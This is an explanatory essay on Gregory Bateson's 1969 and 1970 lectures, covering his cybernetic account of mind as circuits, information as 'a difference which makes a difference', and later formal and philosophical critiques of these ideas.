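# Gregory Bateson's "Pathologies of Epistemology" and the unit of survival

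## The two lectures and what Bateson meant by epistemology

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave "Pathologies of Epistemology" as a conference paper in Hawaii in 1969. It concerns beliefs about mind, self and knowledge that most people in Western societies share without noticing. Bateson argued that these beliefs are false and cause much of the harm those societies do to their surroundings. He made the same case at greater length in a lecture, "Form, Substance and Difference", in New York in January 1970.

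Bateson (1904–1980) was English, the son of William Bateson, a founder of modern genetics. He studied natural sciences and then anthropology at Cambridge. His fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea led to his first well-known book, *Naven* (1936). He then worked in Bali with his wife, the American anthropologist Margaret Mead. During the Second World War he served in Asia with the OSS, the American intelligence service. In the 1940s he joined Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann and others who were developing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Later he studied schizophrenia and family communication in California, and then porpoises; at the time of both lectures he worked at the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii. According to the Institute for Intercultural Studies' *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), an obituary from *American Anthropologist*, he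 never held a regular post in an anthropology department, and his manner divided his audiences. Some readers dismissed him because he went straight from very abstract principles to everyday examples, with only an analogy to connect them. Both lectures do this constantly, which causes some of the difficulties discussed below.

Bateson gave the Hawaii paper at the Second Conference on Mental Health in Asia and the Pacific, at the East-West Center. He was speaking to therapists, and he deliberately borrowed their vocabulary when he called Western ideas pathological or insane. He gave the New York talk, *Form, Substance, and Difference* (Bateson, 1970), at the Harvard Club on 9 January. It was the nineteenth annual lecture in memory of Alfred Korzybski, who founded general semantics, a movement concerned with how language misleads thought. In it, Bateson took up Korzybski's best-known saying,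 that the map is not the territory. The Institute of General Semantics printed the lecture in its bulletin the same year. Both texts then appeared in Bateson's collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), which places the New York lecture before the earlier Hawaii paper.

The two lectures share one argument. People act on premises about what a mind is and where a self ends, and they hold most of them unknowingly. The usual Western premise is that the mind is inside a person, who acts on a world outside. Bateson thought cybernetics had shown this to be wrong, because the processes we call mental run through circuits that include both the body and its surroundings. He added that the unit of survival is the organism together with its environment, so an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself. A false premise about these things may do a people no visible harm for a long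 time, until their technology is powerful enough for them to act on it fully.

### Circuits that settle and circuits that run away

Bateson often explained circuits with a house thermostat. The room cools, a thermometer switch starts the furnace, the furnace warms the room, and the warmth turns the switch off. A circuit is a closed path like this, in which each event causes the next and the last acts back on the first. Feedback occurs when an action's effects return to influence the next action. Here the feedback opposes any departure from the chosen temperature. Holding a variable near a set level in this way is called homeostasis. The weather can push the temperature up and down without changing the setting, which someone has to change by turning the dial.

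Other circuits push in the same direction on every round. In an arms race, an example Bateson used several times, one nation arms because the other looks stronger, and the other then does the same. Suppose each side always answers with a stock a tenth larger than its rival's. Starting from 100 weapons, the first three replies are 110, 121 and 133, and the tenth is about 259. In this process, called runaway, feedback reinforces a deviation, which keeps growing until something else intervenes or the system breaks down.

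A rough way to tell the two apart is to count the links at which more of one thing produces less of the next. A loop with an odd number of such links opposes change, while a loop with none or an even number reinforces it. The thermostat has one, since a warmer room leads to less heat from the furnace. Bateson pointed out that the time a signal takes to travel round the circuit also helps determine whether the system settles, swings back and forth or runs away. A thermostat that responds to the room's temperature ten minutes late will overheat the room and then let it get too cold.

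### A show of hands

Bateson began the 1969 paper by asking, "How many of you will agree that you see me?" Some hands went up, and he remarked that insanity loves company. He said that nobody really saw him, and that each person received pieces of information about him and combined them into an image. Anyone who raised a hand had therefore agreed, without noticing, to several propositions about how information reaches a person, what sort of stuff it is and what sort of universe we know through it.

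Bateson called that bundle of propositions an epistemology. In philosophy the word ordinarily means the theory of knowledge, but he used it for the mostly unconscious premises that a person or a culture holds about what knowing, mind and self are. An epistemological error is a false premise of that kind. He told the audience that such errors are hard to detect and slow to be punished. His example was that everyone present had managed to fly to Hawaii, read papers on psychiatry and find a seat at the table while holding errors he considered very deep.

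### The cigarettes and the matches

By his own account, Bateson had long known in theory that people do not see things directly. He came to feel it in the 1940s, when he visited Adelbert Ames Jr., an ophthalmologist who had set up some fifty demonstrations of depth perception in an empty New York apartment.

In the experiment Bateson described to the conference, a pack of Lucky Strike cigarettes stands on a spike about three feet from the viewer, and a book of matches on another spike at six feet. The viewer first looks at the table freely and correctly says where the two objects are and how big they are. Next he bends down and looks through a round hole in an upright plank at the end of the table. He can now use only one eye and no longer sees the table from above, but both objects still look as they should. Ames then suggests sliding the plank sideways to get parallax, the apparent movement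 of things when the eye moves. Near things shift more than far ones. From a train, the cows beside the track rush backwards while the distant mountains seem almost to travel along with you.

When the plank slides, the viewer immediately sees a book of matches half its proper size at three feet and a pack of cigarettes twice its proper size at six. In *Mind and Nature* (1979), Bateson recalled that even the paper of the pack seemed coarser.

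The plank works hidden levers under the table that move the objects sideways. The near pack travels along with the viewer, as mountains seem to, and the far matches fall behind, as cows seem to. When an eye moves a short distance *x* to the side, a still object at distance *d* swings through an angle of roughly *x*/*d*. If the object itself moves a distance *m* in the same direction, the angle becomes (*x* − *m*)/*d*. For the pack at three feet to look like a still object at six, (*x* − *m*)/3 has to equal *x*/6, so *m* is *x*/2, and the pack must follow the plank at half its speed. For the matches at six feet to look like a still object at three, (*x* − *m*)/6 has to equal *x*/3, so *m* is −*x*, and the matches must move as far as the plank in the opposite direction. The false sizes follow from the false distances, because an object that fills the same angle at the eye from twice as far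 away must be twice as big.

People who look through the hole work this out unconsciously and can't choose not to. This is true whether the skill comes from training or inheritance, though Bateson thought the evidence favoured training.

Ames always showed visitors the real arrangement first, but knowing it did not stop them from seeing the illusion. Bateson found the last demonstration harder than the one with the cigarettes. It used a box about five feet long, lopsided but painted inside to look like a rectangular room through the peephole. Bateson had inspected it and knew its true shape. Wearing prismatic glasses that spoiled his two-eyed depth vision, he had to touch a sheet of paper on the left wall with a stick and then swing hard at another on the right. The back wall was closer on the right, so the stick hit it after about an inch. He knew what correction to make, but he tried perhaps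 fifty times, until his arm ached, and never reached the second paper. By the end, though, the stick was travelling several inches and the room had begun to look lopsided. Ames told him that with more practice people hit the paper easily and learn to see the room as it is.

So the evidence is less bleak than Bateson sometimes made it sound. Repeatedly acting on the error and failing had some effect, although being told the truth had very little. He said much the same to the conference when he compared the matter to insanity, which takes psychotherapy or some very great new experience to change. One visit to a laboratory had not been enough for him, and in the Korzybski lecture he admitted that when he cut down a tree he still thought "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down.

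Before the plank moved, nothing had seemed wrong. A person can get by believing that he simply sees what is there until he meets circumstances the belief does not fit, and Bateson thought much larger mistakes followed the same pattern. He also gave reasons why a culture's premises are hard to dislodge. One is that small habits reinforce them. He told his listeners that his standing and lecturing while they sat reinforced the idea he had come to attack, that one mind can act on others from outside. Some premises also help to make themselves true. A nation that believes in control by force, and expects its neighbours to believe in it too, will get weapons. The neighbours respond in kind, which seems to confirm everybody's belief, so the belief becomes one of the links in the arms race.

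The analogy between parallax and culture is imperfect. The rule of parallax is a very good one that fails when somebody hides levers under the table, whereas the premises about the self that Bateson wanted to change are, on his account, false even while they work. They are more like the viewer's belief that he was just looking and that no rule was involved, which is why the raised hands are relevant. Bateson's claim about culture is also hard to test. He argued that if there is a truth about mind and nature, only societies that think in accordance with it could be stable, but he left open how long an error takes to cause trouble, so a culture that has lasted a thousand years is no evidence against him.

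### Do we never see things themselves?

The show of hands also faces a more basic objection. Ames fooled Bateson's eyes with concealed machinery, which shows that sight can go wrong but not that we see only images in ordinary life, just as a forged signature doesn't show that no signatures are genuine. The demonstration even relies on ordinary sight, because someone has to see the table properly to know that the pack is at three feet, and without that knowledge nobody could tell that there was an illusion.

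Bateson's best reply is that the demonstration shows more than a visual error. The viewer judges distance from the same cues by the same rules whether or not the levers are there. The process gives the right answer when parallax is normal and the wrong one when it is reversed, and the viewer can't feel the difference. So the same unconscious process must also be at work when the viewer judges distance correctly. This seems right, and it is a real finding about perception.

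It still falls short of what Bateson later claimed in *Mind and Nature*, that there is no objective experience and that objects are "my creation". A person may see the pack *by* constructing an image of it, as one hears a friend by means of a telephone. The experiment fits that description just as well as it fits the claim that he sees only the image. Bateson's larger argument does not depend on the stronger claim. It requires that people bring unnoticed assumptions to what they perceive, and that those assumptions sometimes fail and persist even after being pointed out. Ames's table and box show all of this for depth, but they offer only a suggestive comparison for ideas about the self.

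### One word for two questions

Family therapists adopted the word "epistemology" from Bateson. In 1985 Barbara Held and Edward Pols, and separately Paul Dell, objected that his usage conflates how we know with what exists, which philosophers distinguish as epistemology and ontology. The double use persisted, and the reference entry *Epistemology in Family Therapy* describes the term as often covering both.

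A writer who uses one word for both questions can say that nobody has access to the world as it is, and then that the world consists of circuits, without noticing that the second claim requires some of the access that the first denied. Bateson came close to doing this in his New York lecture. He meant to correct a mistake about what minds and organisms really are, but he also said that the territory never gets into the mind at all and that the mental world is only maps of maps.

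In Bateson's defence, he knew the distinction and dropped it deliberately. In an essay on alcoholism published in 1971, he distinguished the two sorts of question as philosophers do, then argued that they cannot be separated in a living person. A person's beliefs about the world shape what he notices and does, which in turn shapes his beliefs, so his net of premises partly confirms itself. Bateson could find no convenient word for the combination. He rejected "cognitive structure" and "character structure" and settled on "epistemology". As psychology this is reasonable. A man who resolves to "fight the bottle" has a belief about what his self is and a way of knowing himself, and it is hard to see how a therapist could change one without changing the other.

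Still, two beliefs that are inseparable in someone's head can need different tests. Anthropologists can study whether Westerners think of the self as ending at the skin, but whether it does end there is a separate question. The bad results of acting on that premise count against it only if they happen in a world that people did not make up. Bateson seems to have accepted this, since he treated premises as true or false and judged them by what happens to people who live by them. On that reading, "maps of maps" is an overstatement, and the critics are right about the word but haven't refuted the argument. Bateson later complicated matters in the glossary of *Mind and Nature* by defining epistemology as a branch of science combined with a branch of philosophy, which makes it a field of study rather than something every person has.

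Family therapists still argue about how epistemology relates to ontology. *Epistemology and Ontology in Family Therapy* (2026) criticises some current approaches for leaving out ontology, the question of what exists, and calls for a philosophy of practice that includes both. It also argues that realists and anti-realists alike can be authoritarian or not, disputing the common worry that a therapist who believes in a real world will tend to impose it on the client.

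## Information as a difference that makes a difference

Bateson spent much of the New York lecture on what reaches people if they never take in the world itself. He began with Korzybski's saying that the map is not the territory, which his audience already accepted. A map of a valley contains no soil or water. Bateson then asked what gets from the territory onto the map, and answered that only differences do. A mapmaker draws a line where land meets water, where the ground rises, or where one kind of vegetation gives way to another. If the territory were uniform, the map could show only its edges, where the uniformity ends.

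Bateson next asked where a difference is located. His piece of paper differed from the wooden lectern in colour, texture and shape, but the difference was not in the paper, the wood, or the space or time between them. A difference that occurs across time is called change. Bateson concluded that a difference is abstract, neither a thing nor an event. For example, when one brother is taller than another, both brothers are somewhere, but the difference in their heights has no location.

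There are also far too many differences for anyone to take in. A piece of chalk differs from the sun, the moon and everything else, and every molecule in it could have been somewhere else. Bateson adapted the example from Kant, whom he understood to say that a piece of chalk contains infinitely many potential facts. The senses pick out a few of these differences and filter out the rest. The selected differences are information, whose elementary unit Bateson defined as "a difference which makes a difference". The chalk differs from the moon whether or not anyone looks, but this difference becomes information only if it changes something in a receiver.

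Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, usually gets the credit for a very similar phrase, "a distinction that makes a difference". His collected papers on information came out in 1969, the year before the lecture, which does not mention him. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) uses the same wording in its account of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines a datum as a lack of uniformity, much as Bateson defined what gets onto a map. Unlike a difference, which can go unnoticed, a distinction suggests somebody who draws it. Bateson doesn't seem to have cared much about this contrast, since he described a world without "distinctions" and then added that he would say "differences".

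### Kicking a stone and kicking a dog

In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson compared kicking a stone with kicking a dog. The stone moves with the energy of the kick, and anyone who knows the force, the weight and the friction can work out where it will stop. The dog may yelp, run or bite, using energy from its food.

In the lecture, Bateson says that a hammer blow drives an impulse through a nail to its point, but that it is misleading to say an impulse travels along a nerve fibre. He preferred "news of a difference", because each stretch of the fibre uses its own metabolic energy to pass the signal on. He admitted exceptions inside and outside the body, and noted that digital computers mix the two arrangements. Energy from behind carries a signal down the wire to the next relay, but each relay has its own supply. A tide-predicting machine, which is analogue, can also compute, although it commonly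 runs entirely on energy from behind.

For this contrast Bateson borrowed two Gnostic terms from Carl Jung's *Seven Sermons to the Dead*, written in 1916. The pleroma is the world in which forces and impacts cause events, and the creatura is the world in which differences do. Bateson called them worlds of explanation because the same events can be described in either way. In one of his examples, a nerve cell C fires only when cells A and B fire together. A physiologist says that two impulses have added up to pass a threshold, while Bateson said that C's firing separates the occasions when A fires with B from those when A fires alone.

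In the creatura, something that never happened can be a cause, because zero differs from one. A letter you do not write can get an angry reply, and a tax form you do not send can prompt the tax office to act. The energy for that response comes from the food the officials have eaten, not from the missing form.

### The letter that does not come

Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, published a way to measure information in 1948. If an outcome has probability *p*, learning that it happened gives −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit and a certainty gives none. If you are 90% sure that a letter will come on Friday, its arrival gives you −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and an empty letterbox gives you −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. Shannon's entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.9 ×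 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

So the silence is about twenty times as informative as the letter, though nothing in the letterbox accounts for the difference. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) makes the general point that Shannon entropy is a property of the range of possible outputs, not of the one that occurs. This vindicates Bateson's claim that absences can have effects, but also limits it. Somebody who was certain that no letter would come learns nothing from an empty letterbox, and the billions of people who don't write to you each day have no effect on you by not writing. An absence has effects only through a receiver that expects something or checks for it, as the tax office does.

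Shannon's measure of information would be the same whether the letter was a shop's catalogue or the cheque that pays your rent. He left meaning out deliberately, because he wanted to know how accurately a line could carry messages of any kind. Bateson's second "difference" adds the condition that the news must affect the receiver.

How much a difference must do to count as information is less clear. On the weakest reading, any effect counts. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) use a test very close to that in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip one bit in a simulated system, then check whether a recipient with two possible states ends up different. In a system without randomness, the intervention transmits exactly one bit if the flip changes the recipient and none if it doesn't. *Computation as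 Organisation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a difference is information only if it alters what the system can do next. One can go further and ask whether the difference affects the system's survival.

Bateson's own usage is closer to the weak sense, in which a difference only needs to have some effect. A joke that you overhear and immediately forget passes his test because it triggered your ears and nerves, even though it has no bearing on whether you survive. The best-developed mathematics concerns survival, so it formalizes a narrower idea than his.

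### Scrambling the correlations

That mathematics comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the correlations between a system and its environment that causally contribute to the system's continued existence. For birds that hide food in a forest and remember where, mutual information, *I*, measures in bits how well their memories match the hiding places. It is the average of log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] over the joint states *x* of the system and *y* of the environment, and it is zero when the two are independent.

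They also measure how well the system has kept going after a chosen time. This measure, which they call viability, *V*, is the negative of the entropy of the system's states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium, so a system that stays alive stays within a small range of states.

In a thought experiment, the birds are moved to random forests, so their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within the year. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster than before, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea is much the same an hour later. The value of the information is the drop in viability, which is high for the birds and very low for the rocks and hurricanes.

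Scrambling everything doesn't show which correlations mattered, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble in part. They use a rule, φ, that lumps some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer tell them apart. Among all the rules that leave viability unchanged, they look for the one that preserves least mutual information. What remains is the amount of semantic information:

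*S* = min *I*(φ), over all φ for which *V*(φ) = *V*

Here *I*(φ) and *V*(φ) are the mutual information and the viability after the lumping, and *V* is the viability without it.

In their computer model, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places. Food is in one of them at random, and the agent starts with correct information about which, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it only matters whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which give an entropy of 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are differences that make no difference. In a second version, the agent moves away from the food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information now lowers its viability, so a difference can also matter because it does harm.

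*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to something more like an animal, a simulated forager that crosses a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. The forager detects food within a radius *R* and collects it within a smaller radius *r*. Noise added to its sensor means that its heading towards food can be off by up to a fixed amount. The paper reports results from 10,000 simulated lives at each of 200 noise levels.

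Moderate noise hardly shortened the forager's life, but beyond a threshold its life expectancy fell steeply. Simple geometry explains the threshold. A forager that heads for food at distance *R* with an error of angle θ passes it at a distance of *R* sin θ, and misses if that exceeds *r*, the distance within which it can collect food. So the largest safe error is the angle whose sine is *r*/*R*. If the forager can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it, that angle is 30 degrees on either side. The safe range is then 60 degrees, a sixth of the full circle, so each detection has to supply log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The threshold did not change when the team changed the forager's speed or gave it other ways of searching.

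Below the threshold noise level, viability still falls slightly as noise increases, because a forager that sets off in slightly the wrong direction travels a little further for each meal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information allows no loss of viability, so some of the precision beyond what the threshold requires also counts as semantic. The threshold of Sowinski and colleagues marks the point where the losses become serious.

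Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not cite Bateson, although they cite the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who has drawn on him. Sowinski and colleagues do not discuss Bateson either. Both groups were trying to fill a gap in Shannon's theory and arrived at an idea close to Bateson's, which gives his idea mild support.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of living things. They report similar thresholds in models of linked oscillators and of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose daisies help to regulate its temperature. Nearly all of this work is still simulation, and the experiments they describe with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules have only been proposed. LuValle and colleagues prove that success in a simple control task requires a minimum amount of information, but they also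 construct controllers with identical information measures, one of which succeeds while another fails. Similarly, a thermostat with crossed wires responds to the temperature as reliably as a good one, but it heats a room that is already hot.

### Which receiver?

Loet Leydesdorff, a Dutch sociologist of science, objected that Bateson's phrase does not yield a quantity. In *The Self-Organization of Meaning and the Reflexive Communication of Information* (2015), he and his co-authors wrote that one cannot specify uncertainty in Bateson's terms. *Mutual Redundancies in Inter-human Communication Systems* (2013) had already argued that Shannon's sums of probabilities and logarithms do not produce a difference that matters to an observer. Bateson's phrase also depends on the receiver. *Toward a Calculus of Redundancy* (2017) points out that the same difference can affect one system but not another.

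Leydesdorff wanted to repair the phrase more than to discard it. In *Luhmann Reconsidered* (2009), he distinguished differences that are only uncertainty in Shannon's sense from the difference they make when a system selects some of them as meaningful. The 2015 paper allows that a difference that makes a difference can be measured in bits, and that the value may be negative.

The 1.37 bits of the five-place model largely meet the demand for a number. Bateson meant information to be relative to a receiver, and Shannon's measure is too. The probability of 0.9 was your expectation, and the postman, who knows what is in the bag, learns nothing by delivering the letter.

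Some of the objection survives, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, the timescale and the boundary between system and environment. They suggest choosing the timescale and boundary that give the most semantic information, but leave that to future work. The calculation also relies on scrambling, which is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) leaves it out. Bateson's definition is still a way of thinking about the families, nations and forests he wanted to discuss, but it doesn't provide a way to measure information in them.

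### Differences and energy

A more damaging objection concerns Bateson's separation of information from physics. Pepperell (2018), in *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy*, notes that Bateson's difference has no place or time and is not subject to forces. He argues that such a thing cannot explain consciousness, which he takes to be a physical process. The difference between a resting neuron and a firing one is an actual state of tension or motion, unlike the abstract difference between 0 and 1. Pepperell proposes the term "actualized difference" and describes energy, force and work as forms of it. He also thinks there is something it is like to be a rope under tension, a far more speculative claim that his objection doesn't depend on.

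One of Bateson's examples supports Pepperell. A heat engine runs on the difference in temperature between a hot source and a cold one, and stops when the difference is gone. Bateson said that a physicist would call this difference available energy, while a student of the creatura would regard the engine as a sense organ that the difference triggers. But the difference drives an ordinary physical device, so it is hard to maintain that the pleroma contains no differences. If it contained none, it is also unclear what would get from the territory onto the map.

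Bateson's point about the dog still holds. Every signal has a physical carrier, but the carrier's energy doesn't determine the size of the effect. Pepperell himself mentions that the light-sensitive cells in our eyes use more energy in the dark and turn off when light strikes them. In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a hamburger with a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to try only one. Without the one bit about where it is, the system misses out on half a million joules on average. At room temperature, acquiring that bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. The benefit is 26 orders of magnitude larger, so the energy of the signal explains almost nothing about the result. Still, the whole calculation is physics, including both the joules and the bits. Bateson was right that there are two kinds of explanation, but he went too far when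 he wrote as if there were two worlds.

### Form and substance

The anthropologist Tim Ingold made a related complaint in *The Perception of the Environment* (2000). He credited Bateson with breaking down the oppositions between reason and emotion, inner and outer, and mind and body, but thought he had kept the most basic one, between form and substance. The lecture supports this reading. Bateson opened it with the ancient quarrel between people who ask what things are made of and people who ask about their pattern, and he clearly preferred the second group. He called pleroma and creatura "the same old dichotomy between mind and substance". He also described two sides of ecology, one concerned with energy and materials and the other with information, and said that they do not fit together very well.

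In his defence, Bateson looked for bridges between pleroma and creatura, including the heat engine and the three nerve cells. If these are two descriptions of the same events, the opposition between them is fairly harmless. A chess move, for example, can also be described as the movement of a piece of wood, without implying that there are two separate worlds.

This doesn't fully answer Ingold, who also rejected the idea that a mind extracts form from a world of mere matter. He held that creatures find meaning by moving about and acting in their surroundings. On that view, the chalk example is a poor place to start, because it presents a finished object and a receiver that only selects from it. Bateson's account of circuits is closer to Ingold's view, because a creature's actions in a circuit change the differences that reach it next.

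## Mind as a property of whole circuits

Bateson defined a mind by how a system is organised and not by what it is made of. In the 1969 paper, Bateson listed four minimal characteristics:

1. The system works with differences.
2. It consists of closed loops or networks of pathways, along which differences and transforms of differences travel. A transform is a coded version, as when a pattern of light becomes a pattern of firing nerves.
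3. The part that responds supplies the energy for many of the events, and the part that triggers them does not.
4. The system corrects itself, towards homeostasis, towards runaway or both. Bateson added that this implies trial and error.

Bateson held that any system organised like this necessarily has a mind. The list does not include consciousness, a word he used only for our occasional awareness of what our perception and thought produce. He believed that most mental processes happen without this awareness.

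### The engine, the tree and the reef

A steam engine with a governor meets all four criteria. The governor is a pair of weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage reduces the fuel supply. The governor responds to the difference between the engine's speed and the speed it is set for. The effects travel from the flywheel to the governor, the fuel supply, the cylinder and back to the flywheel. The arms only adjust the supply, while the fuel provides the power. When a hill slows the engine, the arms drop, more fuel goes in and the speed recovers.

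The recovery isn't always smooth. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson told how engineers consulted the physicist James Clerk Maxwell because some of their engines sped out of control and others oscillated. Maxwell found that they had left time out of their equations, and that the engines' behavior depended on the time constants of the whole circuit.

A simplified calculation shows that whether the engine runs steadily depends on the whole circuit. Suppose a load leaves the engine 10 revolutions a minute too slow, and each trip round the circuit corrects the speed by *k* times the current error. The error after each trip is then (1 − *k*) times the error before it. If *k* is 0.5, the engine is 10 too slow, then 5, then 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, it is 10 too slow, 5 too fast, then 2.5 too slow, and it still settles. If *k* is 2.5, it is 10 too slow, 15 too fast, then 22.5 too slow, and the swings grow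 until something breaks. But *k* is the product of how far the arms move for a given change of speed, how much that movement alters the fuel, and how much the fuel alters the speed. If the first is doubled and the second halved, the engine behaves exactly as before, so nobody can tell from the governor alone whether it will run steadily. Steadiness is an ordinary property that belongs to the whole circuit and to none of its parts.

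Bateson's second example is a man felling a tree with an axe. Differences in the cut face of the tree become differences in his retina, then in his brain, his muscles, the flight of the axe and finally the cut face again. His food supplies the energy, and he aims each stroke according to what the last one did. Bateson concluded that the whole loop, including the tree, corrects the strokes. People usually say "I cut down the tree", as if causation ran one way, from a self to the axe to the tree. Bateson's circuit explains where each stroke lands, but explaining why the man picked up the axe would require a longer circuit, perhaps one that includes a cold house and an empty woodshed.

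Bateson told the conference that a redwood forest or a coral reef has the same general structure. On a reef, fish graze on seaweed that would otherwise smother the coral, and the coral shelters the fish. Every animal responds to differences using energy from its own metabolism. Such systems therefore easily meet the first three criteria. For the fourth, Bateson said only that the total system corrects itself "in various ways", without giving an example.

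### Where a mind stops

In the 1970 lecture, Bateson said that the boundary of a mind depends on which behaviour we want to explain, and that it should not cut any pathway needed to explain that behaviour.

Bateson applied this idea to a blind man who finds his way with a stick. If the system's boundary is at the man's skin, it leaves out the kerb that the stick has just struck, and nobody can explain why he lifts his foot at that moment. A boundary halfway up the stick has the same problem. To explain his walking, you need the whole circuit of street, stick and man. Bateson thought it was nonsense to ask whether the man himself begins at the handle of the stick or at the tip. When the man sits down to lunch, the stick carries no messages that bear on his eating, so it is no longer part of the system.

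Because the rule requires a closed loop, it excludes most things that affect the man's walk, such as the carpenter who made the stick and the sun that warms the street. The carpenter affected the walk, but the man's tapping has no effect on the carpenter.

Under Bateson's rule, a mind has no boundary independent of the question being asked. Most of the circuits that keep a man's temperature steady while he sleeps are inside his skin, and Bateson allowed that there is "thought" of this kind inside the body. So the skin is a good boundary for some purposes and a bad one for others, and the Western premise about the self is wrong mainly when people apply it to behaviour that depends on things outside them. In 1969 Bateson called the lines between a man, his computer and their environment fictitious, but his own rule doesn't support a claim that strong.

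### Immanent mind

Bateson called this kind of mind "immanent" because it exists in the organisation of a system, whereas a transcendent mind would exist apart from the system and direct it. He also disagreed with thinkers such as Samuel Butler and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who gave the smallest particles some mental character. In *Mind and Nature* he argued that a particle without parts has nothing inside it that could interact, so complex behaviour can come only from several particles acting on one another. A particle with parts isn't the smallest unit. He thought scientists might as well "close shop and go fishing" if particles without parts had mental powers, because those powers would be beyond explanation.

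Bateson extended the same reasoning to larger systems, holding that individual minds are subsystems of a larger Mind immanent in the whole of human society and the ecology of the planet. He compared this Mind to God and thought it was perhaps what some people mean by the word. In his "Comment on Part V" of the collected essays, he imagined a species that is disrupting its ecology. A transcendent God would see this and send plagues and pollution, in sorrow or in anger. Immanent mind would bring about the same result without feeling or forgiveness, and excuses would be useless, because it has no separate channel through which to know or judge.

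The larger mind is not reliably wise either. Human minds, with their tools and actions, are parts of it, so human confusion can disorder the whole. Bateson thought that people now had the technology to drive it insane. He told the therapists in Hawaii that its capacity for insanity distinguished it from the Supreme Mind of Aristotle and Aquinas, which could not err.

Bateson's conclusion about the larger Mind is less secure than the cases of the axe and the stick. In those cases, he named a behaviour and traced the circuit that explains it. He named no such behaviour for the larger Mind, so his own rule gives no reason to draw one boundary around the planet instead of many smaller ones.

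### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers later defended a similar but narrower view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently. Under their parity principle, a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it functions as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

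Clark and Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. They argued that Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

Clark and Chalmers are indirectly linked to Bateson through Edwin Hutchins, whose work on navigation at sea they cite. Hutchins said that he took his unit of analysis from Bateson, as Griffiths (2021) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Seen Through the Lens of Bateson’s Ecology of Mind*. But Clark and Chalmers want the outside resource to be reliably available when needed, whereas Bateson's axe is part of the circuit only for an afternoon. They also allow that conscious experience may depend only on what is inside the head. Finally, they still attribute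 the belief in the notebook to Otto, although a circuit in Bateson's sense need not belong to anyone.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being causally coupled to a thinker does not make a thing part of the thinking. The metal strip in a thermostat is closely coupled to the room and bends as the room warms, but only the strip bends. They added that the words in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, which they thought was not true of brain states. The debate continued in *The Extended Mind*, a collection edited by Menary (2010), where Clark replied that nobody supposes the notebook thinks by itself. He argued that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is the part each plays in the larger system.

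Bateson defined a mind as the whole circuit, so the tree is included from the start. He therefore doesn't quite commit the error that Adams and Aizawa describe, which would be to find a mind in the man and then extend it to the tree because the two were coupled. Adams and Aizawa can still object to the definition, on the grounds that "thinking" already names something that happens in brains and that Bateson has changed the subject. One could also describe the felling as a man receiving information from a tree and acting on it. Clark and Chalmers find such descriptions needlessly complicated, but this one leaves out no fact about the strokes. Bateson did establish that nobody can explain the strokes from the brain alone, but whether to call the rest of the circuit "mind" is partly a choice of words.

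### Thermostats and forests

A thermostat, a furnace and a room together meet the four criteria as well as the steam engine does. Bateson accepted this consequence, and said in 1969 that a computer that regulates its own temperature is doing some simple thinking. Many people will take this as proof that the criteria are too loose.

By 1979 Bateson had lengthened his list of criteria to six and said they were useful only in combination. The main addition was a hierarchy in which some messages are about other messages. "Let's play chess", for example, is a message about a game, not a move in it. A thermostat has little of this hierarchy by itself, because a person has to turn the dial. Bateson's "mind" is therefore a matter of degree, and putting a thermostat at the bottom of the scale doesn't imply that it has feelings. His move from this limited sense to words such as "insane" and "God" is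 a problem, because they suggest much more than feedback.

It is harder to decide whether a forest corrects itself as a whole. A forest contains correcting loops. If predators kill too much of their prey, they go hungry, their numbers fall and the prey recover. A street of houses with thermostats also contains such loops, but nothing regulates the temperature of the street.

In Bateson's defense, the loops in a forest are linked, unlike those in separate houses, and linked loops can keep something steady that no single loop controls. To show that this happens in a particular forest, someone would have to disturb a particular variable and see whether feedback restores it. Bateson reported no such test. His fourth criterion also allows runaway, so a reef overgrown with seaweed may qualify as easily as one that has recovered.

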